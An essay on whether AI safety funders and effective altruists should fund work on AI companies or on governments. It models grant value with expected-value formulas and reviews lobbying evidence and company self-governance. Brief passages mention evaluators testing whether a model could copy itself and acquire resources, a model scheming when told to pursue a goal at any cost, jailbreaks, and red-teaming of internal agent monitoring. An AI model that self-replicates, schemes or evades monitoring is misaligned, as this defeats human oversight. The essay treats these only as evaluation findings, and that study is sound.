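# Should AI safety funders and effective altruists prioritise work on AI companies or on governments?

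## The two kinds of governance work and who must choose between them

AI governance covers the norms, company policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, and also the work of improving them. Luke Muehlhauser's definition in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) specifies that these institutions are "not just governments". Technical safety research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, while governance deals with decisions about those systems, such as whether a company trains a more capable model, who tests it beforehand, what happens if the test goes badly, and who may use the result. Many funders of governance work worry about catastrophes involving AI systems that humans can no longer control, new weapons, or a small group gaining lasting power over everyone else.

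A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable in existence. These companies are usually called frontier developers. Their managers decide what to test for and when to release a model. They can change a practice within weeks, but they can also reverse the change. Only a state can compel an unwilling developer to act, or hold all the developers in its territory to the same rule. Left alone, the companies have reason to do too little. As Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder of AI safety work, argued, the rewards for advancing AI come quickly and go to the companies at the frontier, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on others. Anyone who wants to reduce those risks can therefore try to influence the companies or governments. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*,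 a 2026 call for grant applications, describes the same two options: "Either regulation or the companies' own policies will determine those actions."

### What each kind of work consists of

Industry-facing work aims to change what AI companies do without legal compulsion, and it can be done from inside or outside the companies. Inside, policy and governance staff write and apply the company's rules. In 2023, Anthropic's staff published a safety framework, which sets out which dangers the company tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Outside evaluators test models, usually by agreement with the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the nonprofit now called METR examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. Campaigners rely on publicity. In June 2025, the group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, saying the company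 had failed to deliver safety reporting it had promised. Investors can also apply pressure. In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet's shareholders to demand a report on misinformation produced with AI. Companies can also agree on standards among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has drawn up a common scale for rating the severity of "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards.

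When this work succeeds, it leads to self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry sets for itself and can change without a government's consent. Funders have also used this approach outside AI. Coefficient Giving says its grants have improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals, largely by getting corporations to commit to better conditions in their supply chains. AI companies may not respond to pressure as food companies did, because frontier developers are being asked to hold back their main product.

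Government-facing work is meant to change laws, their enforcement, or what officials and legislators know and want. It includes drafting legislation, lobbying and election work. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, published a model bill under which a federal agency would license the most advanced AI systems. Lobbying means putting a case to legislators directly. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the campaign organisation ControlAI has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Election work tries to change who the legislators are. The same post reports that Meta is funding super PACs (US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) to elect state officials friendly to AI. Donors on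 the safety side also give to candidates.

Advising policymakers is less public. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped the supply chain for advanced chips and set out what US policymakers could do with it. Muehlhauser singled out this work as especially informative. Finally, some people take jobs in government. Muehlhauser's employer created a technology policy fellowship to help newcomers start such careers, and Longview, according to its *Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF*, has paid for similar efforts to bring talented people into government in the United States and Europe.

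An activity's kind depends on the decision it is meant to change. The employer is a poor guide, since a company's policy team may spend the morning on an internal rule for releasing models and the afternoon on a reply to a legislator. In 2026 Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. This was government-facing work by a frontier developer, and *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) rightly counted the gift as policy spending, not charity.

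Some activities belong to both kinds of work even by this test. Standards bodies bring company engineers together with national delegations to write technical requirements, which remain optional until a law gives them force. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and a company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Evaluators also serve both companies and governments. A test of whether a model helps a novice build a weapon can inform a company's decision to release the model, and a regulator can later make the same test compulsory. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, yet companies let it examine their unreleased models by voluntary agreement. Longview Philanthropy put both kinds of work under one heading, "Frontier company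 policies", when it invited applicants to design voluntary policies and to research options for regulation.

### Three routes to a change inside a company

It helps to follow an idea for a safety rule until it alters what a developer's engineers do. It can travel by three routes.

Hard governance works through the state. Researchers identify a problem, and think tanks or officials turn the findings into recommendations. Advocates take these to lawmakers, who weigh them against other priorities and may pass a law. Agencies then write regulations that spell out what the law requires, sometimes with a standards body supplying the technical detail. The rule reaches companies only after these steps. Compliance staff interpret it, executives adjust their plans, quality-assurance teams change their checks, and the managers of AI development change the daily work. Inspectors or auditors then examine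 the logs and documents this work produces. Some years later, someone may evaluate whether the law helped.

Industry-wide self-governance begins when companies form a coalition, often in response to a public backlash or new attention from regulators. If their interests overlap enough, they agree on a norm or propose a formal standard, which each company's compliance staff translate into internal policy. The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scale came about this way.

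Company self-governance is the shortest route. A group of employees or investors agrees on an idea and presses the company's leaders, who decide whether to adopt it. In 2018, Google employees organised against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it.

Government-facing work contributes to hard governance, and industry-facing work contributes to both forms of self-governance. Compliance staff and development managers inside a few companies end up implementing the results of both, so the two kinds of work differ mainly in how ideas reach those people and who checks that they are followed. Hard governance involves many more people, and at each step somebody can delay, weaken or drop the idea. But it is the only route with an outside inspector as a regular part of the process. Under self-governance, the company usually checks itself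 or chooses who does. Much of the disagreement about where to put money and people is about how to weigh the extra steps against the benefit of outside inspection.

This simplified scheme leaves out military uses of AI, export controls on chips and agreements between states. Government-facing work can also target these areas, where companies' own rules are no real substitute for government action.

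### Who has to choose

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out which ways of helping others do the most good, and then act on the answer. The Centre for Effective Altruism's definition includes the phrase "compassion and care with evidence and reason", which is quoted in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a harsh criticism of the movement. The movement lost standing when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its main backers, went to prison for fraud. It matters here because private donors with ties to it built up much of the field of AI safety, and because its members habitually compare causes, which makes the choice between companies and governments explicit. Coefficient Giving compares causes by importance, tractability (how much further money can achieve) and neglectedness (how little money and labour a problem already receives).

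Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Coefficient Giving's governance grants aim to get good ideas put into practice "by companies, governments, and other actors", according to its 2026 recruitment notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Coefficient Giving has since split this work between two teams. Caleb Watney leads a new team in Washington for US AI policy, which is meant to build institutions and coalitions that cross party lines, and Muehlhauser's team is now called "AI Governance & International Policy".

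The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn's stated priorities lean towards government action. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, says they include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centres, as well as constructive projects such as AI for healthcare. Outside evaluators recommend the grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) records that twelve evaluators took part in 2025, most under their own names.

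Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors but also runs its own funds. Its Frontier AI Fund supports efforts to shape both "the development and regulation" of frontier AI. Small donors have fewer funds to give to than before, because Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund, to which more than 2,000 people had contributed. Meanwhile, EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, is starting a Transformative AI Fund for technical safety and governance.

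The newest group is people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. About half of its staff take part in a programme in which the company matches donations of equity, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Canelakes notes that the company describes the founders' pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that most holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell. How much these donors can give depends on the share price of a company that stricter regulation would bind. Their judgment may still be right, but they have a reason to examine it, much as Moskovitz and Tuna had a reason to part with their stake.

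### Average, marginal and personal questions

People who ask whether companies or governments matter more may be asking any of three questions, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

The average question is which kind of work has done more good per dollar or per worker so far. The marginal question is which kind would do more good with the next dollar. If *V*(*x*) is the total good that *x* million dollars of one kind of work achieves, the average value per million is *V*(*x*)/*x*, and the marginal value of another million is *V*(*x* + 1) − *V*(*x*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that $50 million of government-facing work has achieved 100 units of good, an average of 2 per million, but the best groups now have all the money they can use, so another million would add only 0.5. Meanwhile, $80 million of industry-facing work has achieved 80 units, an average of 1 per million,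 but a short-staffed evaluator could achieve 1.5 units with another million. The next million should then go to the evaluator, even though government-facing work is twice as good on average. With other numbers, it should go to government-facing work.

Some funders formally consider what additional money would achieve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, bases its recommendations on the marginal values its evaluators specify for the organisations they assess. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* also makes a marginal argument. It calls the big research groups "amazing orgs" but argues that the next donation should go to lobbying groups because they have much less money. They have less partly because of US law. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can receive tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only a little, whereas a 501(c)(4) may lobby freely but its donors get no deduction, and many foundations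 cannot give it much.

This kind of argument depends on knowing what others already fund, which is hard to find out. The author searched Coefficient Giving's published grants for 2025 and found that three of the 158 were for policy work. A commenter then named five more recipients. The author conceded that the search had been rough, but replied that the missing grants had also gone to 501(c)(3) groups, so the gap in funding for lobbying remained.

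The personal question is which work suits a particular person. The answer depends on comparative advantage, which means being better suited to one task than to another, relative to the other people available. A machine-learning engineer with an offer from a frontier developer and a former congressional aide can agree on everything above and rightly take different jobs. Muehlhauser advised that, while strategy is so unclear, people choosing careers should give extra weight to what they learn about themselves and to the skills and standing they build. For those drawn to strategy research, he recommended experience in a key government or a leading AI company, "ideally both".

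Money and people can also be scarce in different places, so an extra dollar and an extra worker may not be most useful in the same place. Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that its biggest constraint was "people, not funding". But a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience, who had read *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, reported seeing only one or two suitable openings in the previous six to twelve months. If lobbying groups lack the money to hire, a donor might do more for them than another applicant would.

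### Positions in the debate, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Jade Leung, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that companies should lead on AI governance. Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that veterans of the field disagreed on most questions, including which intermediate goals do more good than harm. In 2022 Siméon Campos argued that short timelines (the belief that AI will have transformative effects soon) favour work on companies. Michael Dickens favoured advocacy for government regulation to pause or slow AI development in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, and largely kept that ranking in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, the group's farewell, called for more advocacy to policymakers. In 2026 *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* urged individual donors to shift their donations from research to lobbying, while Coefficient Giving and Longview continued to fund both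 kinds of governance work. Shultz, writing the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, objected to effective altruists having so much money to allocate.

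## How to compare their expected value

A funder choosing between a grant for work on companies and one for work on governments has to measure both in the same unit. Expected value, the sum of an action's possible results with each weighted by its probability, lets the funder do this even when one grant is far more likely to fail. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so Coefficient Giving would see them as equally promising.

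For AI, a convenient unit is the share of the total risk of catastrophe that a grant removes. A company policy or a law removes risk only if several things all go right, so its value is mostly a product:

**Value per $1 million = *p* × *s* × *r* × *k* × *t* − *B* + *X***

Here *p* is how much the money raises the probability of adoption, *s* is the share of total risk that comes from the targeted developers, and *r* is the fraction of that share that disappears if they comply. *k* is the probability that the company keeps the measure or the state enforces it, and *t* is the probability that it takes effect in time. *B* is the expected harm from backfire, and *X* is the effect on the other route, since work on companies can help or hinder legislation and vice versa. The size of the total risk doesn't affect the comparison, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and someone who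 puts it at 50% will rank the two grants the same way if they agree on everything else.

### What evidence could inform each factor

The first factor, *p*, is the probability of success with the grant minus the probability without it. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing without the grant and 61% with it, *p* is 1 percentage point. If the bill would have passed anyway, *p* is zero. The economist Karam Kang (2015) followed 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007–8. Kang estimated that, even if nobody else lobbied, one group would have to spend at least $3 million to shift a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, which is at most 0.4 points per million dollars.

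Messages from voters may do better. Michael Dickens's *Writing Your Representatives* draws on two randomised trials in which volunteers contacted some state legislators and not others. Contact raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points in New Hampshire and 12 in Michigan. Scaling this up to Congress, Dickens estimates that changing the outcome of one vote would take about $58 million worth of volunteers' time, so each million dollars' worth would add roughly 1.7 percentage points to the chance of changing it. Each trial covered one bill in one state, so the trials are weak evidence about a contested federal law. An equivalent study of companies would compare developers that campaigners had pressed with similar ones they had ignored, but there are too few frontier developers for that, and they watch each other too closely.

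The value of *s* depends on who will build the most dangerous systems and where, since even a national law applies only within the country's borders. Forecasts of which developers will lead and data on who owns the computing power can help estimate *s*.

People who agree about politics can still disagree about *r*. Safeguard tests and records of past incidents offer some guidance, but no test reproduces the catastrophe. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens says the state AI laws sponsored by Alex Bores and Scott Wiener are a step in the right direction but far too weak to prevent extinction. On that view, *r* is close to zero for such laws and much higher for a halt to frontier development. Someone who expects testing and reporting rules to catch most dangers will give modest laws a high *r*, and may prefer them because they are easier to pass.

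History is more informative about whether measures last. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt call this "policy durability", a term from the political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). In the United States, tradable permits for sulphur dioxide survived strong early opposition, while the tax reform of 1986 gradually unravelled. Similarly, a company's record on earlier promises can inform the estimate of *k*.

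To estimate *t*, a funder has to compare the date a measure becomes binding with the date by which it needs to be. *Informational Lobbying* (Lerner 2020), a review of research on lobbying Congress, reports that lobbyists are more likely to have succeeded after four years than after two. The deadline depends on how fast AI progresses, so a careful funder would do the calculation separately for fast and slow progress.

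Policy work can backfire in several ways. Lerner's own cost model includes a 10% chance that lobbyists will back a harmful policy. Teles and Schmitt warn that an early win can mobilise opponents, and that a minor law can convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem. Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* (2026) that building coalitions can also backfire. A very broad alliance opposes federal pre-emption, meaning a US federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Leicht argues that most of the alliance's members would never give up state laws in return for narrow safety rules, and that the strategy may already have lost one federal bill some co-sponsors.

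A more drastic worry is that warning governments about AI could start an arms race. A commenter raised this in the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a 2026 appeal by ControlAI, which wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The commenter argued that earlier warnings about AI had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments could react in the same way. A defender of the plan replied that the founders, an entrepreneur and a researcher, had carried on with what they already did for a living, whereas democratic governments spread decisions across many people, which should favour caution. Neither side could quantify this risk, but a large enough *B* would outweigh everything else in the formula.

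### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that $1 million spent on companies adds a 10% chance that a leading developer adopts a new safeguard, which can start at once. The same sum spent on government adds a 1% chance that a national law passes. The law would cover far more of the risk than the safeguard, and reduce the risk it covers by more, but it might come too late. Suppose also that neither grant backfires or affects the other route. The table gives each factor's value, and the value at which changing that factor alone would give the two grants equal expected value.

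| Factor | Companies | Equal if it fell to | Government | Equal if it rose to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of adoption (*p*) | 10% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Share of total risk (*s*) | 25% | 12.5% | 80% | impossible |
| Reduction if targets comply (*r*) | 4% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Kept or enforced (*k*) | 40% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| In time (*t*) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| **Total risk removed** | **0.04%** | | **0.02%** | |

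The grant for work on companies has twice the expected value of the grant for work on governments. If the total risk of catastrophe were 10%, the grant for work on companies would lower that risk by one chance in 25,000.

The government grant would match the company grant if it added 2 percentage points to the chance of passage. At Kang's 0.4 points per million, it would remove 0.008% of total risk, a fifth of what the company grant achieves. At Dickens's 1.7 points, it would remove 0.034%, almost as much as the company grant. The ranking therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point, and published estimates for different kinds of advocacy fall on both sides of the table's 1%.

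Even a law that reached every developer would remove only 0.025%, so wider coverage alone would not bring the government grant level with the company grant. The gap would close if the law's effect were twice as deep, if the law were certain to arrive in time, or if any one of the five company factors were halved. It would also close if the true values of *p*, *r*, *k* and *t* for government were each only about a fifth higher than in the table.

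The same formula can be applied to ControlAI's appeal. The group put the chance of a ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year, which averages 0.2 percentage points per million dollars if one year is enough. This is lower than the 1% in the table, but the 10% already accounts for the ban's enforcement and its reach over the major powers, so multiplying by *s* and *k* would count those obstacles twice. If the ban came in time and removed the whole risk, each million would remove 0.2% of it on average, five times as much as the company grant. If the campaign needed five years at that budget, each million would remove the same amount as the company grant.

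### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are independent, and several of them are clearly correlated. Suppose that in a favourable political climate the million adds 2 percentage points to the chance of passage and enforcement is 80% likely, while in a hostile climate it adds nothing and enforcement is 20% likely. If the two climates are equally probable, the averages are the 1% and 50% in the table, but the true value of the grant is 60% higher than the table's because the grant helps passage only when enforcement is also likely.

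Bargaining has the opposite effect, because legislators often weaken a bill to get it through, so a high *p* tends to come with a low *r*. A law that passes only because of one extra grant also nearly failed, and its opponents will probably be strong enough to deny it funding or repeal it. To account for this, funders can estimate each factor assuming that the earlier steps have gone as described, in this case that a narrow majority has just passed a weakened bill. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, raised the same problem with Lerner's model, which treats a campaign's cost and chance of success as unrelated. The commenter wanted separate models for different situations, such as pushing a new idea or defending an existing policy.

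The most important probabilities are also too small to measure. If 10% of bills pass without extra lobbying, detecting a rise to 11% by the usual statistical standards would require nearly 15,000 comparable bills with the extra lobbying and as many without it. Kang's study covered 538 policies, and its estimate depends on a game-theoretic model of how rival lobbies behave. No future study will show whether *p* for a particular AI bill is 1% or 2%.

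Averages also mislead when a few successes account for most of the value. Kang found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because opposing sides cancelled each other out. But Ashwin Rode found that lobbying lowered the 2009–10 Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points.

Suppose a funder thinks it 90% likely that a million adds only 0.2% to a bill's chances, and 10% likely that it adds 8.2% because this is the rare bill that a small effort can decide. The mean is 1%, as in the table, and four-fifths of it comes from the rare case. A funder who used the most likely figure, 0.2%, would value the grant at a fifth of its expected value. An expected value comparison uses the mean, though Dickens finds it perverse that greater uncertainty about an activity can make it look more appealing.

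Coefficient Giving accepts this consequence. In 2016, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it said it was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Some of its attempts to change companies and governments have succeeded. Its grantees' campaigns won cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 food companies, and a housing movement that it backed early won zoning reforms in California and New York City. Other attempts have disappointed. After COVID-19 it paid for advocacy on pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came through.

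### Who deserves the credit

Funders would like to estimate *p* from the past successes of the groups that ask them for money. This requires knowing what each group caused, which Teles and Schmitt argue is close to impossible in politics. They compare two American campaigns that used similar methods over many years. The health-care campaign ended in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The climate campaign had a former vice president, an Oscar-winning film and the support of large businesses, but its bill never reached the Senate floor. They write that the difference may have been mainly luck. Although no law is the work of one group, many groups will claim to have been decisive in passing any law that succeeds.

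Even a donor who knew exactly how a law was passed could misjudge how much each group contributed. If five groups worked on the law and it would have failed without any one of them, each can truthfully say that the law depended on it, and a donor who adds up their claims will count five laws. If any four of the five would have been enough, then by the same test none of them made a difference, although the law depended on their combined work. A single donor can reasonably ask what one more grant would change. But donors who fund the same campaign have to judge their grants jointly, or they will claim too much in the first case and give up too early in the second.

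Company decisions are no easier to trace to a single influence. When a developer delays a model or publishes a test result, its managers may have heard from their own safety staff, an outside evaluator, a journalist and a large customer in the same month. Outsiders rarely see the minutes of internal meetings, and a company has reason to present a concession as its own idea.

One response is to count something nearer to the group's own work. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that in sixteen months about three full-time advisers in Britain persuaded 125 politicians from several parties to sign a statement that recognises the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation. ControlAI started with no contacts, so it can fairly claim credit for most of those signatures. But a signature is several steps short of a law, and those steps are hard to estimate.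 Teles and Schmitt would rather judge organisations than campaigns, by how well they read and adapt to a changing situation. They also advise funders to measure the return on all their grants over many years, since luck then averages out. This helps a funder who has been giving for a decade much more than one making a first grant in a young field.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists more often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned the three into a product, which *Against neglectedness* sets out before criticising it:

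- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

The percentages cancel when multiplied, which leaves the marginal value of an extra person or dollar.

Importance, neglectedness and tractability match the factors in the formula fairly well. Importance corresponds to *s* × *r*, the risk that would disappear if the measure worked as intended. Neglectedness and tractability together make up *p*, and tractability also includes *k* and *t*. In the invented example, suppose donors already spend $50 million a year on government-facing work. Another million is a 2% increase, and if each 1% increase adds half a percentage point to the chance of passage, *p* is 1%. If donors spend $20 million a year on work with companies, another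 million is a 5% increase, and if each 1% increase adds two percentage points to the chance of success, *p* is 10%.

In this calculation, neglectedness affects the result only through *p*. A funder who has already estimated what the next million would add, and then favours government because few others fund it, has counted neglectedness twice. *Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours definitions give this term too much weight. Dickens, who prefers advocacy to technical research partly because it is more neglected, suggests that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the money already invested. That is plausible where the first dollars buy the cheapest gains, but it fails where a law needs a coalition of a certain size to pass, because a small budget then achieves nothing.

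*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* observes that importance usually decides which broad cause people choose, while disputes over strategy within a cause tend to be about tractability and "can get vicious". The choice between companies and governments is a dispute within a cause, but importance still matters because a law and a company policy can differ widely in how much risk they cover. The three terms don't naturally account for the chance that work backfires, so a funder who uses them has to consider it separately.

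### Whether to write the numbers down

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, opposed basing decisions entirely on such formulas. His example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people sensibly choose the second, but ranking the two by estimated value alone would put the first ahead.

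The formal version starts from a prior, meaning what one would expect of a grant before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, the corrected value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out this analysis for GiveWell. In the invented example, suppose a typical million spent on AI safety removes 0.01% of total risk, with a standard deviation of 0.01%. If the company estimate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.03%, it shrinks to 0.013%. If the government estimate of 0.02% has a standard error of only 0.01%, it shrinks to 0.015%, which makes the government grant the better one. If the errors were swapped, the company grant would stay ahead, at 0.025% to 0.011%.

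Correcting estimates towards a prior shrinks the most extravagant ones most. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate *X* has a standard error equal to *X*, the corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). This value falls as *X* rises above 1, so beyond that point a larger estimate implies a smaller expected value.

Choosing the highest of many rough estimates makes matters worse, because the winner is probably one whose errors happened to be favourable, a problem statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) reports that Luke Muehlhauser thought the Bayesian correction "straightforward", while Karnofsky acknowledged serious difficulties in making it formally. One difficulty, according to Karnofsky's own post, is that nobody knows which past efforts should set the prior. For an AI bill, the prior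 could be based on all lobbying campaigns, all safety grants or all new technology laws, and these would give very different answers.

ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* lists six barriers to a ban and says in a footnote that its probabilities come mostly from "gut feeling". Critics complained that its original title made a guess look more authoritative than it was. One asked why a budget of $500 million should buy a 30% chance and not 3% or 0.003%. One of the appeal's writers replied that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar figures. The writer had tried multiplying the probabilities for each barrier but grew wary of this method because anyone can lower the result by listing more barriers. The writer added that any model of public opinion ultimately rests on guesses.

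That last point is correct but limited. A funder who gives the hypothetical million to a lobbying group without any arithmetic is still acting as if *p* were above 2%, or as if some other factor were better than the table shows. Leaving the guess unstated protects it from criticism without improving it. Lerner made a similar defence, hoping that a flawed model was more useful than none. The commenter from Founders Pledge disagreed, arguing that people trust models too much and that a poor one can discourage further inquiry. Lerner's results would mislead a reader who remembered only the median cost of saving a year of healthy life. That was $879, but the 95% range ran from below zero, where the policy does harm, to almost $28 million.

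Karnofsky's objection applies more to relying on the final figure than to listing the factors. Two people who fill in the table differently can see whether they disagree about Congress, companies' promises or the date of dangerous AI, and can look for evidence on that point. Less numerical methods have some of the same benefits. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* scores campaigns on nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, as a supplement to expert judgement. Coefficient Giving often considers how much a grant would achieve at best and how much damage it could do at worst. Its staff also forecast each grant's odds of success and check the forecasts later. One of ControlAI's critics asked for such a record, showing that past forecasts of costs and results had usually come true. This record cannot confirm *p*, since nobody sees what would have happened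 without the grant, but it gives a funder some reason to prefer one group's guess to another's.

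## Changing what AI companies do voluntarily, and whether the changes last

In the invented example, the company grant was the better choice only if the chance that the developer would keep its new safeguard was above 20%. The grant also had the advantage of speed. The conduct of AI companies since 2018 offers some evidence on whether they keep safeguards, how quickly they adopt them, and what gets them to do so.

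### The argument that companies should lead

In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, the transcript of a 2018 talk, Leung (2019) treated AI governance as a way to solve a collective action problem, in which each actor has reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Leung accepted that states look like the natural leaders, since only they can legislate and they have a mandate to look after the public good, but thought them ill-equipped for the early stages. Legislation is slow and is written as if the technology won't change. A state's authority stops at its borders, while AI companies work across them. Most governments also lacked staff who could judge where AI was heading, so they would tend either to clamp down early out of fear or to act too late.

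Private developers have fewer of these disadvantages because their researchers see new capabilities first and their managers are used to running supply chains and serving customers in many countries.

Leung based the case on companies' self-interest rather than goodwill. Badly designed regulation cuts into companies' profits, as biotechnology firms learned from product bans and export controls, so a company has reason to do in advance what a sensible regulator would ask. It can also lose customers and employees if it offends public opinion, and in the long run it needs working markets and stable societies to sell anything. Some firms had already done this, such as the DNA-synthesis companies that screened orders for dangerous uses before US policy called for it.

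Leung added that companies must lead but are not enough on their own, because they cannot pass laws, their interests sometimes differ from the public's, and outside groups have to check whether they comply. The goal was governance that is "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable".

Governments' lack of expertise is a weaker reason to focus on companies than it used to be, because governments have since hired people who understand frontier models, for example at Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies still move faster than legislatures. The argument about scale was always weaker than it looked, because a multinational can apply its own rule in every country where it works but cannot apply it to competitors, who are what make this a collective action problem. A company's incentive to forestall harsh regulation also fades once it stops expecting any.

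### Staff

Employees can influence managers because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and hear of risky plans before outsiders do. The standard example is the 2018 protest by Google employees against Project Maven. But a questioner at Leung's talk pointed out that Microsoft had said it would do the kind of government work that Google's engineers had rejected. Leung replied that some companies plausibly care about such questions, while others don't and "can get away with it". A successful staff protest at one company may do little good if the customer switches to another supplier.

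A single well-placed employee can sometimes change a great deal. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. The person who led the work describes pushing for the change for about a year in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The rewrite removed a promise to pause, so people who value that promise will count this as influence in the wrong direction.

Employees lose influence when managers can keep them quiet or do without them. In an open letter that Ferreras quotes, AI company employees wrote that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left after the company replaced its original board. Their departure may have sent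 a signal, but it also removed many of the people most likely to object next time.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says his job was to talk to METR, an outside evaluator, and that OpenAI objected to how he did it. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

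Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, OpenAI alone decided what its safety staff could share and what would happen to those it judged to have broken the rule. This will probably make employees who deal with outside evaluators more careful, whether or not the company intended that.

A company can give its staff more protection. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), employees may report breaches anonymously and can choose to report to an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. The board receives a summary every quarter. Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see its risk assessments without redactions, which makes it harder for managers to mislead the public unnoticed. But Anthropic's board can amend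 the policy that contains these protections.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator depends on the developer to give it access to the model and to take the results into account when making decisions. The evaluator can find something the company missed, or make it embarrassing for the company to ignore something it already knew.

Leicht, in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that the second step usually fails. Evaluators publish alarming results but rarely recommend for or against release, and the developer releases the model anyway. If nothing bad follows, opponents of regulation can say that evaluators worried about the last model too. Leicht also thinks evaluators have reason to produce dramatic findings about what a model can do, because these attract press coverage and even suit developers, since a frightening capability is also impressive. These findings often persuade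 nobody new. If a model schemes after a tester has told it to pursue a goal at any cost, readers who were already worried conclude that it is dangerous, while sceptics say it was following instructions. Leicht proposes that somebody, not necessarily the evaluator, turn each set of results into a recommendation, which could range from no release to release without limits.

Companies sometimes respond to outside evaluations. After METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), OpenAI described wider monitoring of its models in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). Evaluators are well placed to prompt changes of this kind because the company can fix the problem without delaying a product.

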